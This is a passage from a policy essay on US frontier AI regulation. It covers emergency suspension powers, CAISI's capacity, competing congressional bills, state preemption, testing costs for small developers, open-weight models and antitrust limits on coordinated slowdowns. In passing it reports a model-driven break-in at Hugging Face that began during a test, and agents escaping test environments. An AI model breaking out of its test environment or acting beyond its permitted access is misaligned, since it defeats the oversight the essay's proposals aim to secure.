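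Nothing required the government to check whether it was right. Commerce's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. Anthropic could negotiate, but it had no ordinary way to make Commerce defend its evidence.

A better arrangement would combine an agency's speed with a court's independence. Commerce could suspend a model on its own written finding, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to show a judge by June 26 what the bypass could do. This would meet Mowshowitz's demand that the government take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, and it would address much of the worry about presidents who abuse emergency powers. It wouldn't help if an administration chose not to act.

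The White House is still adding duties without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This adds a deadline to the White House Accord, which had none. This president or a future one could drop the deadline as easily as the Force set it.

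### Whether a federal body could do the work

An agency also needs people who can tell a serious bypass from a minor one. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it has lost its director, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised it.

In mid-2025 CAISI had about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten, with nothing left for computers. CAISI has still done useful work, completing more than 40 evaluations. But to block a model, it would need findings that survive a challenge from a company with far more experts.

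The best-known estimate of what a stronger centre would cost, from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, is $155–275 million to set up an enlarged "CAISI+" and $67–155 million a year to run it. These are initial estimates by one fellow in a part-time policy programme, not an official budget, and they predate Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face.

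The plan calls for 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing centre that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The centre would need this security because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and anyone who stole them would have the model. The memo cites an estimate that the centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000.

A draft House bill in June would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. That is within the memo's range for running costs, but the memo's lowest estimates for setting up the centre and running it for three years total $356 million, which is $56 million more than the bill would provide. Congress can afford the difference, and even the highest set-up estimate equals only about five days of Larkspur's revenue. Time is a harder problem, because by the memo's estimate the centre would take more than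 18 months to reach full capacity.

The centre's staff might also be stretched. Suppose five developers each released a model every four to six weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in June, and every model needed 30 days of testing. The centre would need about five teams working at all times. The staff the memo proposes would allow 16 to 30 people per team. Having a second team repeat every important result would double the number of teams needed.

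CAISI could probably support a narrow emergency power fairly soon, with help from the national laboratories and intelligence agencies. But it isn't ready to approve every frontier model before release. If Congress gave it that job next year without the staff to do it, developers would have to wait or officials would approve models they hadn't properly examined.

### The federal bills in early December

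Congress has three main bills to choose from, all new or newly revised. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, outlined changes to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
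|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department; CAISI could set limits on development |
| Testing duty | Independent verification organisations assess developers; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal use and before release |
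| Blocking power | The government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders to halt a model |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Company support | OpenAI backed parts of the July version | None known | None known |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. The July version would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license the outside organisations that assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties. But the bill sets no binding safety standards,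 so Larkspur could release L5 on day 31 unless the secretary intervened.

OpenAI supports the bill's mandatory outside audits. CBS News described this, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for a third party to assess developers' work. The commitment is real, but auditing is the part of the bill that leaves OpenAI free to make its own release decisions.

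Under the MONITOR Act, Larkspur would need approval to release L5. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Licensing would improve on what happened in June in one respect, because Larkspur would know before the launch that it needed permission. But Larkspur could not release the model until it was approved, so a staff shortage would hurt developers more under this bill than under the FRONTIER Act. Because the approval requirement applies to release, Larkspur might not need permission if it kept L5 for its own research.

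The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three that clearly deals with that case, because evaluators would test L5 before Larkspur's own staff could use it. The evaluators might have discovered its hacking ability about two months earlier than in the original example. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the break-in at Hugging Face closely fits that description.

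The draft's weak point is timing. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that finished a new model every six months would finish three in that time. Until the evaluators were in place, the secretary could legally halt models but would have little of the testing needed to use that power well, and officials would still rely mostly on what companies told them. This would be better than the situation in June, because Congress would have set conditions for using the power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the power as reserved for "serious and immediate danger" and subject to due process.

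A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which inspired it. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore miss the break-in, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

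The penalty for defying an emergency order under that bill would be up to $20 million a day. Larkspur's revenue is about $55 million a day, so it could afford to keep L5 running while it contested the order, at least if L5 brought in a large part of that revenue.

### Why the bills now leave state laws alone

In June, federal legislation seemed likely to come at the expense of state laws. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Unions and consumer groups objected. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026)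 considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

The two sponsors turned the frontier safety part into the FRONTIER Act in July. Its preemption was narrower, but it would still have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's November revision drops that ban and overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

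The industry still wants a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The association estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Most of those state laws have nothing to do with frontier safety.

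The industry has a better argument against letting states block models. If every state could suspend a model on its own evidence, a developer might have to win the same technical dispute several times, before officials with less expertise than CAISI and no access to classified tests. But this power could protect the public when the White House refuses to act. Congress could settle this by letting states ask a federal judge to suspend a model under the same criteria that apply to Commerce. That would keep one standard, and the administration would no longer be the only party able to bring a case.

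### The chances of passing a law

Democrats take control of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and sponsors must introduce them again. Trump could veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

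Maloy, a Republican from Utah, is important to the SAFE AI Act despite being its only Republican sponsor. The bill's sponsors have the hardest task because they are asking the most of a president who prefers "self-policing". The FRONTIER Act could probably attract more Republicans, particularly if Obernolte returned, but its revised provisions on state law leave out what many of them wanted from a federal bill.

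### The view that all of this does too little

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar don't want anyone to be able to approve the most capable models. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Common Dreams, Sanders compared merely slowing AI development to easing off the gas when a driver heading for a cliff should brake.

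The case for a ban rests on the limits of testing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any licensing scheme, because a regulator who must approve or refuse each model will face pressure to treat the tests as proof of safety.

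Someone would still have to apply a ban. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Current models beat most people at some tasks and fail at others, so an official would have to decide which tasks count and run the tests. Congress would have settled what happens to a superintelligent model, but the new department would have to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent.

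Other critics accept regulation but distrust the companies that ask for it. On 18 November, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

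The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so the statement is better read as evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of people who otherwise disagree than as a petition for a ban or any particular bill. Its complaint also matters for who should decide when to stop a model, because a company that can cancel its own promise to pause is a poor choice to make that decision.

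Amodei's essay of 30 November contains Anthropic's fullest answer to this kind of criticism. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. The point about authoritarian states has force against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would bind only companies within reach of US law, but less against an international ban that China also accepted. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop", though this promise leaves the decision with Anthropic.

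Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Yoon may underrate the plan's safety thresholds, which could hold a model back for longer than the 60-to-90-day wait, but Amodei hasn't said where they should be set.

Charlie Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doesn't believe Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is its own October draft, which contained few of the essay's ideas. Amodei has promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing it. He proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it. The SAFE AI Act draft appeared two days later, with embedded evaluators, tests before internal use, a power to block models, limits on the pace of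 development and room for stronger state laws. Anthropic's position on that draft will be a fair test of Bullock's prediction.

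## Whether mandatory testing would shut out smaller developers

A company may ask for regulation because it fears what it is building, or because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. David Sacks attributed the second motive to Anthropic while he was the White House's AI adviser, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", The Decoder reported. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. His reply doesn't address the argument that regulation would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

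### How testing could protect the largest companies

The argument has four steps:

1. A thorough test of a model costs about the same whoever made the model.
2. A large developer can spread that cost over billions of dollars in sales, and a small one can't.
3. Some small developers therefore give up, and others never start.
4. The large developers face less competition, so they can charge more and recover what they spent on testing.

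In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Sacks argued that the costs of mandatory testing are fixed and that big labs can absorb them, "especially when their product is a single model family" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thinks mandatory testing can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the strategy economists call raising rivals' costs to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and wants governments to require of everyone else. The Italian newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the closures because they sold more illegal alcohol when bars were shut. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic is playing both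 parts. It also cites the $5.3 billion that organisations spent on federal lobbying in 2025 as proof that companies want rules. This is weak evidence because companies also lobby for contracts, tax breaks and fewer rules.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere cares more about who writes the rules than about what they cost. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he wrote that the dispute is over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". According to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. His "cartel" charge therefore applies better to a standards body that three large developers set up for themselves than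 to a law passed by Congress.

Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said the AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry" and that it "sure sounds like moat digging", NDTV Profit reported. A month earlier he had thought competition among developers looked healthy because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing models almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But those are all large companies that a testing law would cover, so their rivalry doesn't show that small developers are competing at the frontier and could be driven out of it.

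### What testing costs, and for whom

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year. Neither sum is the price of an audit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which argues that such rules would strangle new companies, wrongly describes the $1 billion as a payment from Anthropic to Accenture.

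CAISI's work suggests a much lower cost for a single evaluation. It completed more than 40 in its first two years or so of testing. If its budget was about $10 million a year throughout, it spent an average of less than $500,000 on each evaluation, even if the whole budget went to them. The full cost was probably higher, because this figure leaves out the developers' own staff and computing power, and help from other agencies.

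The table compares these figures, and the hypothetical $3 million audit from the Larkspur example, with company revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $47 billion a year by mid-2026, according to R&D World. The middle company is hypothetical and has just reached the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework. Bracken is the hypothetical 15-person company that adapts an open-weight model.

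| Cost | Anthropic, $47 billion | New covered developer, $500 million | Bracken, $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, $500,000 | 0.001% of revenue | 0.1% | 17% |
| Yearly audit, $3 million | 0.006% | 0.6% | 100% |
| A programme like Anthropic's, $200 million a year | 0.4% | 40% | About 67 times its revenue |

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. An audit that would cost Anthropic a tiny share of its revenue would take all of Bracken's. But a company with $500 million could afford both the evaluation and the audit. It would struggle only if regulators began to treat Anthropic's spending as the standard, which is a good reason to write down what an adequate evaluation involves.

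Comparing the cost of evaluation with revenue also understates the burden. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, and spending $50 million a quarter on evaluation would equal about 9% of that.

Opponents of regulation often cite more alarming figures for start-ups. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) refers to an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers, in which a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If nothing else changed, the extra cost was 20% of revenue, so the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. The result is a warning about adding rules for companies that already face many, such as makers of hiring software, rather than an estimate of what frontier testing would cost.

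Entering the frontier market costs much more than any of these tests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms that make such systems. For a company that spends $300 million on a model, a $500,000 evaluation and a $3 million audit would add a little over 1% to that cost.

Delay could harm small developers more than fees. A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend a sixth of it during a 30-day test, while Larkspur could rely on income from its older models. A small developer with one product therefore has the most to gain from a firm deadline for the testers.

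Sacks's point about custom models also needs an answer. Suppose a company adapts 200 models a year for different clients. At $500,000 each, evaluating them all would cost $100 million, which almost no such company could survive. Larkspur, by contrast, might release six models and pay $3 million. The obvious remedy is to test the original model once and to test an adapted version only if the changes could add a dangerous ability. Training a model to find security holes would require a new test, unlike training it on a retailer's returns policy.

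### Which companies a threshold exempts

None of the main proposals would require testing for every AI model. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wants the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. Whether a law exempts these groups depends on what its threshold measures.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but its effect changes as technology improves. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a training run of that size costs $40 million today, and the price of computing halves every two years. In six years the same run would cost $5 million, and a law based only on this threshold would cover many companies that it once exempted. Training methods improve too, so by then a developer might build a dangerous model with much less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would then cover small companies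 with ordinary models and miss some dangerous models. Raising the threshold would exempt more of those small companies, but it would also miss more dangerous models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, prefers thresholds based on revenue. It argues in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* that computing power and training costs won't reliably separate small companies from large ones, because both try to build successful models. Revenue better indicates which companies can afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a company with no customers can still train a model that helps people attack hospitals.

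Anthropic's framework combines a computing threshold with a minimum for revenue or research spending. This combination favors small companies, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut them out. Even Cohere might be exempt. Jones (2025) reported in *Cohere on 'the right side' of the AI bubble, CEO says* that investors valued the company at $7 billion last December, a fiftieth of Anthropic's valuation. Valuation isn't revenue, but Cohere would have to spend the equivalent of a seventh of its valuation on research every year to reach the $1 billion threshold.

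The exemption may not last, though. Anthropic doesn't say whether the revenue and spending conditions would survive a later switch to a capability threshold. If they were dropped, Bracken might have to meet the same duties as Larkspur.

Congress could protect both safety and small companies by requiring tests for every model above a capability threshold and paying for the tests when the developer is small. If 20 small developers a year had models above the threshold, evaluating them at $500,000 each would cost $10 million. That is a tenth of the yearly budget that the draft House bill in June would have given CAISI, though the government would still have to find the testers.

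### Open-weight models

Sacks expects a testing requirement to be hardest on open-weight models. In July he saw merit in a FINRA-style regulator, but by late August he was calling it a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga (2026). He fears that voluntary testing will become law and that regulators will then hold open and closed models to the same safety standards despite their technical differences.

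The same standard would be harder for an open model to meet. If L5 is closed, Larkspur can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and fix a safeguard that fails. If Larkspur publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals out of their own copy, and Larkspur may never know. A tester should therefore give a closed model credit for its safeguards but give an open one very little. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but for safety reasons.

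Testing an open model before release means estimating what other people could turn it into. The testers would remove its safeguards, train it further on hacking or biology, connect it to good tools and measure the result. They can't anticipate every later change, so even a careful test could underestimate the danger. But testing before release is more important for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

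Developers could reduce the uncertainty by releasing models in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A gap longer than eleven days would give testers more time to study a model in public use while its developer could still withdraw it.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, also makes a safety case for leaving open models alone. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he argues that wide access helps people secure their own systems and that open models make a monopoly less likely. A small hospital that can't afford a security firm, for example, might use an open model to find its weak points before an attacker does. Naam would reconsider if he believed that a single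 model could pose a material risk of extinction, so his argument applies only to the models he expects.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs by risk. Software companies can fix a security hole within days, so giving defenders a powerful model could do a lot of good. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, so a model that helped people make a new virus might do much more harm than good. One rule for all open models therefore makes little sense.

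OpenAI doesn't want safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. A capability threshold would exempt those models without any special rule. But Lehane also expects open models to get closer and closer to today's frontier, so a blanket exemption for them would gradually cover abilities the law was meant to control.

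An evaluator should also consider which models people can already download. If an American company wants to publish a model no more dangerous than Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Kimi K3's weights are already public, blocking the American model would protect almost nobody and would mainly send its users to Moonshot.

### How an American body could reach Chinese developers

If American models had to wait for mandatory tests and Chinese ones didn't, some customers would switch. The Chinese model Kimi K3 made this problem urgent. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

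Thomas's proposal to bar American cloud companies from offering unapproved foreign models would matter much more to a developer that wants American business customers than to one that gives its model away or to Zhipu AI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes that security comes from broad access to technology, according to TechCentral.

Open weights do help a regulator in one way, because an American body can download and test the model without permission. It would have to wait for the release, but within days it could warn hospitals and software companies about what it found. For closed Chinese models, it would need cooperation from the developers or Beijing. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help only after something had gone wrong, but the two governments could use the same contacts to work towards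 shared tests.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Gomez thinks Amodei's call for looser antitrust rules for safety work should raise red flags. Frontier developers compete partly on how capable their models are and how soon they release them, and an agreement to slow down would limit both. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Car makers couldn't simply agree to stop improving their engines, and AI developers may not be able to make a similar agreement.

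Such an agreement might violate antitrust law even if it was made with good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

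Other kinds of cooperation are legally safer. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a new way to bypass safeguards, both could make better products and still compete. Companies had federal guidelines for judging which kinds were legally safer until the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. aicentral reports in *The "Safety" Cartel* that the Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement but hadn't issued one. The think tank ICLE has proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations, which might help small developers work together but would probably do little for the three market leaders.

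Amodei accepted in September that some coordination would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law. Lehane said OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks, and compared it to cooperation among airlines.

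OpenAI may be right about sharing test methods and reporting incidents, but its position is harder to defend for the limits it proposed in November. Under that proposal, developers would agree on a perplexity score that none of them would cross until monitoring improved. This would jointly limit how good their products can be, and Amodei's caution makes most sense for that kind of agreement.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff would solve part of the problem. NDTV Profit reported that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September, senators had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. OpenAI could use this exemption to warn its competitors about agents that escape their test environment. As described, the bill wouldn't let the companies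 agree on when to train or release their next models.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay within hours on 12 September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

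The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and publicly praising a competitor's essay isn't necessarily one. The July statement asked governments to act, and companies may generally lobby together, even for laws that would limit competition. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for rules, but they argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

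Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a legitimate reason to want a mandate. If Congress set the limits, each developer would be obeying a law instead of keeping a private agreement with its competitors. The mandate might also protect them from new competitors, so their request for it isn't evidence of which benefit they want more.

### What would distinguish capture from sincere support

The best evidence that a company isn't backing regulation to gain a competitive advantage would be its support for rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors. Anthropic's support for compulsory embedded evaluators doesn't prove much by this standard. It already has them, so a law would add little to its costs and more to the costs of companies that don't.

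The proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor is better evidence of sincerity. The wait would most hurt companies whose research depends heavily on AI, and METR found that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. Amodei's safety thresholds would also apply to the most advanced developer first, which would give others time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose either rule. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

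Anthropic's delay to its next model counts in its favour too, because no law makes its rivals wait. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need figures to judge how much. Even a costly delay shows only that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, and a company can do that and still ask for rules that suit it.

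The leaked October bill points to a different kind of self-interest. Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that orders to stop a model would expire after 45 days, and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew them. The bill would also have barred states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports. Rules this weak wouldn't keep start-ups out, because they would protect every developer from regulators, including Anthropic. Checking for regulatory capture therefore means looking at whether a company's private drafts are weaker than its public essays, as well as whether its rules hurt competitors.

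Simple comparisons of perplexity may make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit because those models divide text into smaller pieces. If OpenAI accepted an outside body's measure that corrected for this, even when its own models came out closest to the limit, that would be good evidence that it wants the limit for safety.

The companies could also show good faith in how they divide the cost of testing. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost Anthropic $47 million a year, a developer at the $500 million threshold $500,000, and Bracken $3,000. A company trying to shut out small developers would oppose such a levy, especially if the money paid for start-ups' tests. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators, but its framework doesn't specify how much each developer would pay.
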